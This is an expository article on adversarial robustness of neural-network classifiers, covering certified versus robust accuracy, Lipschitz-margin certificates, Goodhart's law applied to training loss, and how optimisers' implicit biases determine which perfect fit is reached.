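# Training accuracy versus certified robustness in learned classifiers

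## Training accuracy, guaranteed robustness and Goodhart's law

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. A learned classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's numerical parameters, called weights, until its answers match the labels, and large neural networks often match every label in the training set. Matching these labels doesn't ensure that a network classifies very similar inputs correctly. For many such networks, someone can change a correctly classified image by less than a viewer would notice and get a different answer.

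*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of small input changes that alter a classifier's prediction to two groups working independently. Battista Biggio and co-workers treated the evasion of a trained classifier as a minimisation problem. Christian Szegedy and co-workers found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Many of the defences that followed withstood existing attacks but failed against better ones. Part of the field therefore turned to guarantees, meaning proofs that no small change to an input can alter the prediction. A classifier with such a guarantee must still fit labelled examples, and the two aims may not be compatible. One hypothesis about why they might conflict is Goodhart's law, which comes from economics. Testing it requires some definitions.

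### Scores, losses and perturbations

For an input x, a neural-network classifier computes a real-valued score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. If f_i(x) is the score of class i and y is the correct class, the logit margin is f_y(x) minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

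Training needs a quantity that an algorithm can lower smoothly, and a count of mistakes changes only in jumps. The usual substitute is the cross-entropy loss, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write in terms of score differences alone:

loss(x, y) = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(f_i(x) − f_y(x)))

With two classes, a logit margin of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, a margin of 2 gives 0.13 and a margin of 5 gives 0.007. The empirical risk is the average of this loss over the training examples. If the loss on an example is below log 2 (about 0.69), every rival score is below f_y and the classifier gets that example right. A low enough empirical risk therefore guarantees that training accuracy, the share of training examples classified correctly, is 100 per cent. The loss can keep falling after that, because no finite margin brings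 it to zero.

Standard accuracy is the share of correct answers on unperturbed test inputs, which are not used in training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an adversarial example as a point x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where the change δ has size at most ε. This perturbation radius ε is meaningful only once a norm, a way of measuring size, is specified. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate.

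The choice of norm matters a great deal in high dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets each one change by two of the 255 brightness steps, and changing all of them by that amount gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.43, about 55 times the nominal radius. Zhao shows that for a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If all 3,072 weights have size 0.01, the shift is 0.24, compared with 0.004 under an ℓ2 radius of the same 2/255. The ℓ∞ shift is large because the attacker can make the tiny contributions from all the coordinates move the score in the same direction.

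The robust risk replaces each input by its worst perturbation before taking the expected loss:

robust risk = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

For a neural network, the maximum loss under perturbation usually cannot be computed exactly, and Melis and colleagues describe the two standard substitutes. Adversarial training minimises the loss found by an attack, which is a search for a damaging perturbation. This loss is no higher than the true maximum. Certified training minimises a calculated upper bound on the maximum.

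A prediction is stable at an input x, for a radius ε, if no perturbation of x within ε changes it. "Stability" here always has that meaning, not how smoothly training proceeds or, as in learning theory, how much the trained model would change if one training example were replaced. A certificate is a computed proof that a prediction is stable at a given input for a stated radius.

### Three accuracies and two gaps

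Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within ε. The zero perturbation is one of these, so every input that counts towards robust accuracy counts towards standard accuracy too. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that carry a certificate at radius ε. A sound certificate can exist only where the prediction really is stable. Hence, for any classifier and any radius,

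certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ standard accuracy.

The fragility gap is standard accuracy minus robust accuracy, or the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that some small perturbation would flip. The proof gap is robust accuracy minus certified accuracy, or the share of inputs on which the classifier is right and stable but nobody has proved it stable. Shrinking the fragility gap at a given radius without giving up standard accuracy requires a different model, while a better proof method can shrink the proof gap without changing the model.

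Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network trained with aggressive data augmentation may be hard to fool, but with no way to prove it. For a linear classifier, simple algebra gives the exact distance from any input to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, but that distance may be tiny. Robustness remains hard to prove partly because exact verification of the common ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known method can take enormously long in the worst case.

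Robust accuracy is rarely known exactly, but it lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit because a stronger attack may succeed on inputs where a weaker one failed. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports both limits for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The first two rows below come from *CTBENCH* and the third from Melis and colleagues. All use an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and the last two columns are calculated by subtraction.

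| Training method | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Fragility gap (points) | Proof gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 88.67 | 72.41 | ≈ 0 | at least 16.26 | at most 72.41 |
| Certified training (MTL-IBP) | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 11.13 to 14.41 | at most 3.28 |
| Certified training (AD-CERT) | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 10.82 to 14.13 | at most 3.31 |

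The near-zero entry is a rougher estimate than the others because the benchmark extrapolates it from the first ten images. The verifier did not succeed on any of them within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ten failures in a row would not be unusual even if the verifier could succeed on one image in ten. But the gap between this entry and the other rows is too large for that uncertainty to matter much.

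In the third row, AD-CERT trains a "student" network partly to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher", whose scores are in the first row. The student's certified accuracy is 65 per cent, compared with about zero for the teacher, but its accuracy under attack is four points lower. The student's robustness is therefore mostly easier to prove, not greater. It is doubtful that the student is more robust than its teacher, and it may be slightly less so. Certified accuracy alone would mislead a reader about which network is harder to fool.

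### The Lipschitz certificate

Researchers can compute certificates in several ways, such as bounding the range of each layer's outputs or taking a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The method with the simplest algebra uses the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit change in its input. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) combined this constant with the logit margin in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*.

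Suppose the vector of scores f has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation δ changes the scores by some vector Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x), and by the definition of L the length of Δ is at most L‖δ‖. The lead of class y over a rival class j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. This is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has +1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and that vector has length √2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

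|Δ_y − Δ_j| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

Before the perturbation the lead over every rival was at least the logit margin m. It stays positive as long as √2 · L · ‖δ‖ is smaller than m, so no perturbation shorter than

radius = m / (√2 · L)

can change the prediction.

If m = 2 and L = 4, the radius is 2 / (4√2), or about 0.35. A perturbation of that length can move the score vector by at most 1.41. The most damaging change of that size lowers the leading score by 1 and raises the runner-up by 1, which exactly cancels the lead of 2. The factor is √2 rather than 2 because the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the combined change, so the two scores cannot both move by the full 1.41. A designer can also use the formula to find the margin needed for a chosen radius, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) does: with L = 4, a guaranteed radius of 0.5 requires a logit margin of at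 least 2.83. The factor changes for other norms. Brau and colleagues' general theorem uses 2 instead of √2 when the ℓ∞ norm measures both inputs and scores.

The certified radius depends on L as well as the margin. A second network with a margin of 20 and L = 80 has a certified radius of 0.18, half that of the first, although its cross-entropy loss on the same example is far lower. This is a reason to suspect that training loss might be a bad guide to stability. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) makes the point in general terms. It treats cross-entropy as a smooth stand-in for maximising the logit margin, and a larger logit margin need not move the input further from the decision boundary. That distance, called the distance margin, determines whether an attack can succeed. Whether a larger logit margin increases the certified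 radius depends on how L changes, and L may well grow too.

The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance margin, sometimes a very loose one. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound on L and takes little computation. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying them amounts to assuming that every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of the spectral norms is 100, but together the two layers stretch no vector by more than a factor of 10.

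Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this slack in a network trained without any control on L. Their computed bound on L was 39.9 times the largest slope they could find anywhere. Using the largest slope near each input instead gained a further factor of 1.13, and the smallest perturbation found by an attack was 1.82 times the resulting radius. The product of these factors is roughly 80, which probably overstates the slack, since a search can miss both the steepest slope and the smallest successful perturbation. But nearly all of it comes from the first factor, the computation of L. A tiny Lipschitz certificate for an ordinarily trained network is therefore weak evidence of fragility, because much of the shortfall may be part of the proof gap.

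A certificate can also hold for a wrong prediction, because the formula uses the predicted class's lead over its nearest rival and not the true label. If a network with L = 4 classifies an image of a cat as a dog with a lead of 2, the certificate proves that it will also classify every input within a distance of 0.35 as a dog. Brau and colleagues give the same warning. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs that are both certified and correctly classified. In the extreme case, a classifier that always answers "cat" is stable at every radius, but on ten equally common classes its standard, robust and certified accuracies are all 10 per cent.

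### Goodhart's law, weak and strong

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put the idea more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being reliable once people adopt it as a target. In that version the law is so general that almost any disappointing result can pass for an example of it.

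El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, state Goodhart's law precisely enough that it could be false. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ the discrepancy. They model optimisation as selecting the candidates with the highest M, and examine how M and G relate among those candidates. In the weak form of the law, increasing M further does not increase G. In the strong form, increasing M further reduces G.

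Which form appears depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. If the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponentially distributed, the expected goal rises and then levels off as the selection threshold rises. If the discrepancy follows a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, the expected goal rises, then falls sharply, and ends up where it would have been without selection. Candidates with a low goal value need a larger discrepancy to reach the threshold, and under a power law a larger discrepancy also tends to exceed the threshold by more, so these candidates get a disproportionate share of the highest scores.

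A measure can also lose its correlation with the goal without causing harm. When goal and discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation among top candidates fades towards zero while the goal keeps improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case and distinguish it from the weak case, in which the goal stays below its maximum. A fading correlation is therefore not enough to show that a measure has failed without also checking how the goal changes.

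For classifiers, the measure is training loss or training accuracy, and the goal is a prediction that is right and provably stable. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius expresses that goal as a number. The discrepancy then has three parts:

training accuracy − certified accuracy = (training accuracy − standard accuracy) + fragility gap + proof gap.

The first part is ordinary overfitting, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang give as an example of Goodhart's law, though they concede that they cannot yet use their analysis to predict it. The other two parts are specific to robustness. The theorems about tails do not carry over directly, because they mostly assume that goal and discrepancy are independent. Among networks that all reach 100 per cent training accuracy, the discrepancy is 100 minus the goal, so the goal fully determines it. The distinction between useless and harmful optimisation does carry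 over.

Evidence for the weak form would be a training run, or a family of otherwise similar networks, in which the loss keeps falling while certified accuracy levels off below what other training could reach. Evidence for the strong form would have to show certified accuracy peaking and then declining as the loss falls further, with the data, architecture, radius and proving method held constant. The case would be stronger still if stopping earlier restored the lost accuracy. When certified accuracy declines, accuracy under a strong attack helps show which gap has widened. If accuracy under attack also falls, the model is probably becoming more fragile, whereas if it holds steady, it is more likely that the proofs are getting harder to find.

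The common finding of perfect training accuracy with no certified accuracy does not by itself show either form of Goodhart's law. The law concerns a relation that held and then broke when the measure was optimized, but training accuracy may never have tracked certified robustness in such a network. If certified accuracy is zero throughout training, it also cannot decline, so a harmful effect would be invisible. The average certified radius, or certified accuracy at a smaller ε, can reveal such an effect.

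In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that strong Goodhart failure is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, since developers of general-purpose AI cannot say in advance where the breaking point lies. That argument may hold for systems whose goals nobody can write down, but classifiers are an easier case because their goal is defined. Researchers can bound it from above and below at every stage of training, so they have little need to assume in advance whether strong Goodhart failure will occur.

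Goodhart's own work on machine learning suggests that the effect may also depend on choices other than the loss. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, study regressions fitted to clean data when people later manipulate the inputs at a known cost. With quadratic costs, the resulting bias is proportional to the strength of the ridge penalty, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. The result does not transfer directly to adversarial perturbations, which are the worst within a radius rather than the product of weighing costs against benefits. Still, it is a reason not to assume in advance that penalising the weights protects a model against altered inputs.

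## What driving the training loss to zero does to weights and certificates

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights can always lower the cross-entropy loss further, unless training penalises large weights. Every logit margin is then positive, so doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles each margin and lowers the loss on every example. With two classes and a margin of 2, doubling the margin cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.018. Repeated doubling brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights minimise it.

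Scaling up the weights eventually stops lowering the loss if the model can't avoid getting at least one example wrong. If a linear model gets an example wrong by a margin of 1, multiplying the scores by c raises the loss on that example above c, and for large c this outweighs the lower loss on other examples. Linear models on overlapping classes therefore usually have finite best weights. Large neural networks can usually fit every example, so they need another limit, such as a penalty on the weights or a cap on the Lipschitz constant.

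### Why the Lipschitz constant must diverge

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove a result that covers every way of reaching zero loss, not only rescaling the last layer. With two classes, a network needs just one score f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. If the labels y are +1 and −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). If the average loss tends to zero on a training set with at least one input from each class, then the network's Lipschitz constant tends to infinity, at least one weight matrix grows without limit, and the predicted probabilities on the training set tend to 0 or 1.

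The proof needs only one example from each class. Losses are never negative, so their average can tend to zero only if each of them does. The score of the positive example x₁ must therefore tend to +∞ and the score of the negative example x₂ to −∞. The distance between the two inputs is fixed, so the slope

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

tends to infinity, and the Lipschitz constant is at least as large as this slope. The claim about the weights follows because the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant (for activations such as ReLU, which never stretch distances). A product of a fixed number of factors cannot grow without limit while every factor stays bounded. Strictly, this shows that the largest spectral norm diverges, though the layer that has it may change along the way.

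The growth that the theorem requires is slow. If every training example has a loss of at most some small value ℓ, every score has size at least about log(1/ℓ). If two examples from opposite classes are a distance d apart, the Lipschitz constant must then be at least about 2·log(1/ℓ)/d. For d = 10, a loss of one thousandth requires a constant of about 1.4. Reducing the loss to one millionth only doubles this requirement, to about 2.8, whereas moving the two examples ten times closer together multiplies it by ten.

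### The same boundary at every scale

In the simplest case, Béthune and colleagues place two training points at −1 and 1, with labels −1 and +1. The classifier f(x) = wx, with w > 0, has a loss of log(1 + e^(−w)) on each point.

| Weight w | Training loss | Probability of the correct class | Distance margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 | 1 |

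The loss falls by a factor of almost 7,000 between the first row and the last, but the decision boundary stays at x = 0, a distance of 1 from each point. The Lipschitz-certified radius at the training points also stays at 1, because for a single score it is |f(x)| / L, and both |f(x)| and L equal w at those points.

In this example, w diverges very slowly under gradient descent because the slope of the loss, −1/(1 + e^w), shrinks almost as fast as the loss itself. Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent needs roughly 220,000 steps to reach w = 10 and nearly five billion to reach w = 20. Béthune and colleagues suggest that such vanishing gradients, together with rounding in 32-bit arithmetic, help explain why few practitioners noticed the problem. In their experiments, second-order methods in 64-bit arithmetic did diverge, as expected from the theory.

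The distance margin also stays constant under rescaling in higher dimensions. Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive number leaves the highest score highest at every input, including every perturbed input. Standard and robust accuracy therefore stay the same, and an adversarial example for the original network is also one for the rescaled network. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network with constant 1 and the same decision boundary. The original network is no more fragile than the new one, even if its constant was a million.

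Growing weights alone are therefore not evidence that a classifier is becoming more fragile. If the end of a training run only enlarged the scores, the loss would keep falling while certified accuracy stayed the same. That would fit the weak form of Goodhart's law if different training could have reached a higher certified accuracy, but it wouldn't fit the strong form.

### Slack in the layer product

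In practice, training changes more than the overall scale of the weights, and it can weaken a certificate without moving the decision boundary. Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so the certificate that is easy to compute uses the product of the layers' spectral norms, which also includes stretching that never reaches the output.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be larger than a network's true Lipschitz constant, which makes the certified radius too small. For example, consider the two-layer linear network f(x) = v·Wx, where v = (1, 0) and W is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 10. The first layer multiplies the second coordinate by 10, but the second layer multiplies it by 0, so f(x) = x₁ and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The spectral norms are 10 for W and 1 for v, so their product is 10. At the input (2, 0), the distance to the boundary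 is 2, but the certificate from the product covers a radius of only 0.2.

Cross-entropy doesn't correct this, because it depends only on the scores. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 would leave every prediction and loss unchanged but cut the certified radius to 0.002. The derivative of the loss with respect to that entry is zero as long as v gives the second coordinate zero weight. Training can also reduce the slack by accident. If the first entry of W grew from 1 to 10, the true constant would equal the product, 10, and the certificate would be exact. Growth in the weights loosens the bound only if it happens mainly in directions that the later layers don't use.

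Depth makes the product of layer norms a much looser bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes a refinement by Virmaux and Scaman that accounts for the alignment between the directions that consecutive layers stretch most. When each layer has a single dominant direction and these directions are random and independent, a wide network's product is too large by a factor of about π for every pair of consecutive layers. The total factor is about 30,000 for ten layers and 10²⁴ for fifty. The directions in a trained network aren't independent, so these figures illustrate how the slack compounds but don't estimate it for any particular network.

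The bound still compounds in networks with shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output. The bound for each such block is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the path inside it, so sixteen blocks give a product of 65,536 even if every inner path has a constant of only 1. Standard transformers have no finite product, because dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

Random noise in training can also increase the product. Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses a small batch of examples, so the weights jitter around the path they would follow with the full training set. The spectral norm is a convex function of the weights, so this jitter raises it on average. For instance, a layer with the single row (10, 0) has spectral norm 10, and changing the second entry by either +1 or −1 raises it to 10.05. The mathematical model in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*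 includes a term for this effect, which is never negative and is proportional to the learning rate. The model also has a term for the average gradient, which can be negative and large enough to outweigh the noise, so the survey goes too far in concluding that the bound increases irreversibly.

### Measured growth

Béthune and colleagues looked for the divergence in a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Validation accuracy exceeded 98 per cent after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then stayed between 98.5 and 99.5 per cent. Over 25 epochs, the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix grew about fivefold and was still rising. The growth was stronger with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, than with stochastic gradient descent, and it appeared in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The experiment confirms that weights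 keep growing long after accuracy stops improving, but it does not show that the network became more fragile, since a fivefold rescaling of the scores could produce the same growth.

Estimates of the Lipschitz constant are more informative. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bound it from above by the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants and from below by the steepest slope at any training example. They first tracked both bounds in fully connected networks trained on MNIST1D, a small set of 40-number signals in ten classes. With 256 hidden units, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold.

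The tightness of a certificate depends on the ratio between the two estimates. By Khromov and Singh's own factors, that ratio rose by only 5 per cent in the narrower network and fell by three quarters in the wider one. Most of the growth in these small networks was therefore in the actual slope of the function, not in the slack. Khromov and Singh describe the estimates as drifting apart, which is true of the absolute difference in the narrower network. Late in training, from epoch 2,500 to epoch 83,000, the fitted growth rates for that network imply that the upper estimate rose almost eightfold but the lower one only fivefold. Certificates based on the product therefore shrank over that period unless the logit margins also rose almost eightfold.

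For ResNet50, a deep image classifier with 50 layers, the upper estimate was already about 10²⁷ before training on the ImageNet photographs began. The gap between the two estimates later grew to about 40 orders of magnitude. According to the fitted rates, the upper estimate rose about twentyfold over the last 30 of 90 epochs, while the lower estimate rose by about a fifth. The fit for the upper estimate is rough, but the estimate clearly rose, even though training included a small amount of weight decay. This late increase made no practical difference, because a certificate based on a constant of 10²⁷ is already useless.

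The lower estimate is probably much closer to the true constant than the layer product is. Khromov and Singh tested this on a two-dimensional problem with 45 training points, where they could sample the whole input region densely. The steepest slope at a training point was 135.8, the steepest among a million sampled points was 144.2, and the layer product was 389.1. The steepest slopes lay near the decision boundary, and the training points were close enough to it for the lower estimate to come near the sampled maximum. For a smaller ImageNet network, ResNet18, they averaged pairs of the images with the steepest slopes and found that slopes at these new inputs were higher by less than a factor of two. Neither check rules out a steeper slope elsewhere in the 150,528-dimensional input space, so the lower estimate can't replace the layer product in a certificate. If the true constant is larger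 than the estimate, the certified radius is too large and the proof is invalid.

Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with squared-error loss, which has its minimum at finite scores, so neither cross-entropy nor the divergence theorem can fully explain the growth. Under any loss, a network that must give different answers to nearby inputs needs a steep slope between them. Their experiments with shuffled labels support this explanation. As the share of random labels rose, the lower estimate increased while the network could still fit them and fell once it could not. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* reports only a decline in the layer product as label noise increases, which may be because it measures a different quantity or covers a narrower range of conditions.

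Some ordinary networks are also fragile, so even a perfect proof could certify only a small radius. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. A ResNet-56 trained in the ordinary way has a logit margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which by the certificate formula corresponds to a margin of 0.34. The ordinary network's margin is thirty times larger and its cross-entropy loss on the image is more than a thousand times lower, yet the distance to its decision boundary is less than a third of the other network's certified radius.

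Loose bounds cannot explain this difference, because no valid certificate for the ResNet-56 could exceed 0.07, however good the estimate of L. Scale cannot explain it either, because dividing the ResNet-56's scores by any constant would not move its decision boundary. The difference must lie in the shape of the function that training produced, and many functions of different shapes can fit the same training examples perfectly. The comparison covers one image and two networks that differ in design as well as training, so it doesn't show how common the reversal is or that low loss caused it.

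## Which perfect fit gradient descent finds

When many networks fit the training set perfectly, the loss alone doesn't determine which one a training run reaches. The outcome also depends on the optimiser, because different rules for updating the weights lead to different solutions. Researchers call an optimiser's tendency to reach particular solutions its implicit bias. In linear classifiers, the implicit bias of gradient descent leads to the most robust perfect fit, but in some networks with one hidden layer it leads to a fragile fit even though a far more robust one exists.

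### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier for two classes has a single score, w·x + b. With labels y of +1 and −1, the signed score y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can lower the signed score by at most ε‖w‖, and a perturbation straight towards the decision boundary lowers it by exactly that amount. The distance margin is therefore

y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖.

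The Lipschitz constant of the score is ‖w‖, so for linear classifiers the Lipschitz certificate has no slack.

A classifier's margin is the smallest distance margin of any training example, so the classifier with the largest margin also keeps all its training answers under the largest possible perturbation radius. Maximum margin and maximum robustness are therefore the same property in linear models. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) explain this with a result from robust optimisation in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*. Scaling the weights until the smallest signed score is 1 makes the margin 1/‖w‖, so the most robust fit also has the smallest ‖w‖ of all classifiers whose signed scores are at least 1.

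In 2018, Daniel Soudry and co-workers proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier whenever some linear classifier fits the training set. Convergence in direction means that w/‖w‖ approaches a limit while the weight vector w grows without bound. This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training examples to w, and an example with signed score s has a coefficient of roughly e^(−s). If two examples have signed scores of 5 and 10, the one nearer the boundary counts about 150 times as much. Once w has doubled, the scores are 10 and 20, and the nearer example counts about 22,000 times as much. Later steps therefore depend almost entirely on the examples closest to the boundary, and they turn the boundary away from those examples.

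In this case, lowering the loss after training accuracy has reached 100 per cent makes the classifier more robust, which is the opposite of what Goodhart's law would predict. It also needs no choice of radius, which Faghri and colleagues contrast with adversarial training, where ε must be chosen in advance. If ε is far too large, adversarial training produces a classifier that always predicts the most common label. Even with a suitable ε, it may misclassify one training example to gain confidence on the others, because it minimises an average. The margin guarantee covers only the training examples, and test inputs may lie closer to the boundary.

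### When the attack uses a different norm

The fit that gradient descent finds matches the most robust fit when perturbations are measured in the ℓ2 norm, but not generally in other norms. The worst shift that an ℓ∞ attack can cause in a linear score depends on the sum of the absolute weights, so the fit most robust to ℓ∞ attacks minimises that sum. Under an ℓ1 attack, where the total change across all coordinates is at most ε, the worst shift is ε times the largest absolute weight.

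Faghri and colleagues show that sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step, converges to the fit most robust to ℓ1 attacks. They also show that coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, converges to the fit most robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

A small example shows how harmful a mismatch can be. Suppose there are two training examples, x and −x, with opposite labels. The first coordinate of x is 1 and the other 100 are 0.1. Starting from zero, all three optimisers fit both examples and drive the loss towards zero, but they reach different weights.

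| Optimiser | Final weights, up to scale | ℓ1 distance to boundary | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | All equal | 11 | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| Gradient descent | Proportional to x | 2 | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Coordinate descent | First coordinate only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gradient descent finds the fit with the largest ℓ2 distance, but that fit's ℓ∞ distance is less than a fifth of the largest possible because it puts some weight on each of the 100 weak coordinates. With 10,000 weak coordinates of 0.01, the ℓ∞ distance would fall to 0.02, while the ℓ2 distance would still be 1.41.

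The mismatch matters in practice because many robustness benchmarks use ℓ∞ attacks, while developers often train with Adam. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) summarises and extends earlier proofs that, for linear models, Adam with a decaying learning rate has the same bias as sign descent. In the table, sign descent is the worst of the three choices against an ℓ∞ attack.

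The architecture can also change the norm. A linear convolutional network computes a linear function of its input, like an ordinary linear classifier. But Faghri and colleagues show that gradient descent on its layers leads to robustness against perturbations whose largest Fourier coefficient is bounded. Merely writing the classifier as a product of layers can therefore change which linear function gradient descent finds.

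### A margin in parameter space

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and later Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, extended the margin theorem to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights and biases by α multiplies the score by α^L for some fixed L. A ReLU network with one hidden layer, and biases only in that layer, has L = 2. The theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It applies once the average exponential loss on n examples falls below 1/n, which can happen only if the network classifies every example correctly. A similar threshold works for the logistic loss.

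The loss then tends to zero, and the vector θ of all weights and biases converges in direction to a KKT point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i · f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, but it may not even be a local minimum. The theorem holds for any network width and any initial weights, as long as training reaches the loss threshold.

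The problem looks like its linear counterpart, but θ now contains the weights of every layer. In a linear classifier, the weight vector is also the slope of the score, so small weights mean that the score changes slowly as the input moves. A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Σ v_j · ReLU(w_j·x + b_j),

and its slope at an input is the sum of v_j·w_j over the neurons active there. The norm of θ counts every neuron in the network, including those that are inactive at that input. A network can therefore have a gentle slope near every training example and still have a very large parameter norm.

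Suppose there are 2,500 training examples in 10,000 dimensions, half in each class, each of length 100 and all at right angles to one another. A network can fit them with two neurons, one with weights proportional to the sum of the positive examples and the other to the sum of the negative ones. It can also fit them with a separate neuron for each example, using a negative bias to keep that neuron inactive on all the others. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) uses the second design to prove that robust networks exist for such data.

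Both networks can give every training example a signed score of exactly 1. When each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are scaled to minimise the sum of squared parameters, that sum is about 1.4 for the two-neuron network and about 5,000 for the other. But a perturbation of length 2 is enough to move any training example to the two-neuron network's decision boundary, while the other network is robust to perturbations of up to about 25. The two-neuron network therefore has a much larger parameter margin despite being less robust.

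Other optimisers have implicit biases towards other parameter margins. For smooth homogeneous networks and decaying learning rates, Gronich and Vardi prove that Adam tends towards a margin that measures θ by its largest entry. Muon, a newer optimiser that updates whole weight matrices, tends towards one that uses the largest spectral norm of any layer. Muon's margin is more closely linked to certificates. If every layer of a deep linear network has a spectral norm of at most 1, the network's Lipschitz constant is also at most 1, so the signed score of each training example is a certified radius. The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU networks, which are not smooth, and it again guarantees only a KKT point.

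The result for Adam depends on the learning-rate schedule. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, show that Adam with a constant learning rate doesn't maximise any fixed margin of the usual kind in linear networks of more than two layers. The direction it converges to depends on the initial weights. So even for networks that compute only linear functions, knowing the data, the architecture and the optimiser may not be enough to predict which perfect fit Adam will reach.

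### Fragile networks where robust ones exist

Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient flow on ReLU networks with one hidden layer can produce a network that is fragile at every training example. They assume m training inputs of length √d in d dimensions, nearly at right angles, with a fixed share in each class. They also require m to be at most roughly d/(3(1 + p)), where p is the largest inner product between two inputs. Under these assumptions, every network at a KKT point changes its classification of every training example under a perturbation of order √(d/m), although a network robust to perturbations of order √d exists.

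This theorem has two main limitations. It covers the training examples but not new inputs, and it requires fewer examples than input dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions, so it's well outside this range. Vardi and colleagues partly relax the second limitation by allowing more examples if only a few of them have the smallest signed score. In their experiments, the same perturbation also changed the answers on almost all the training examples when there were many more examples than dimensions.

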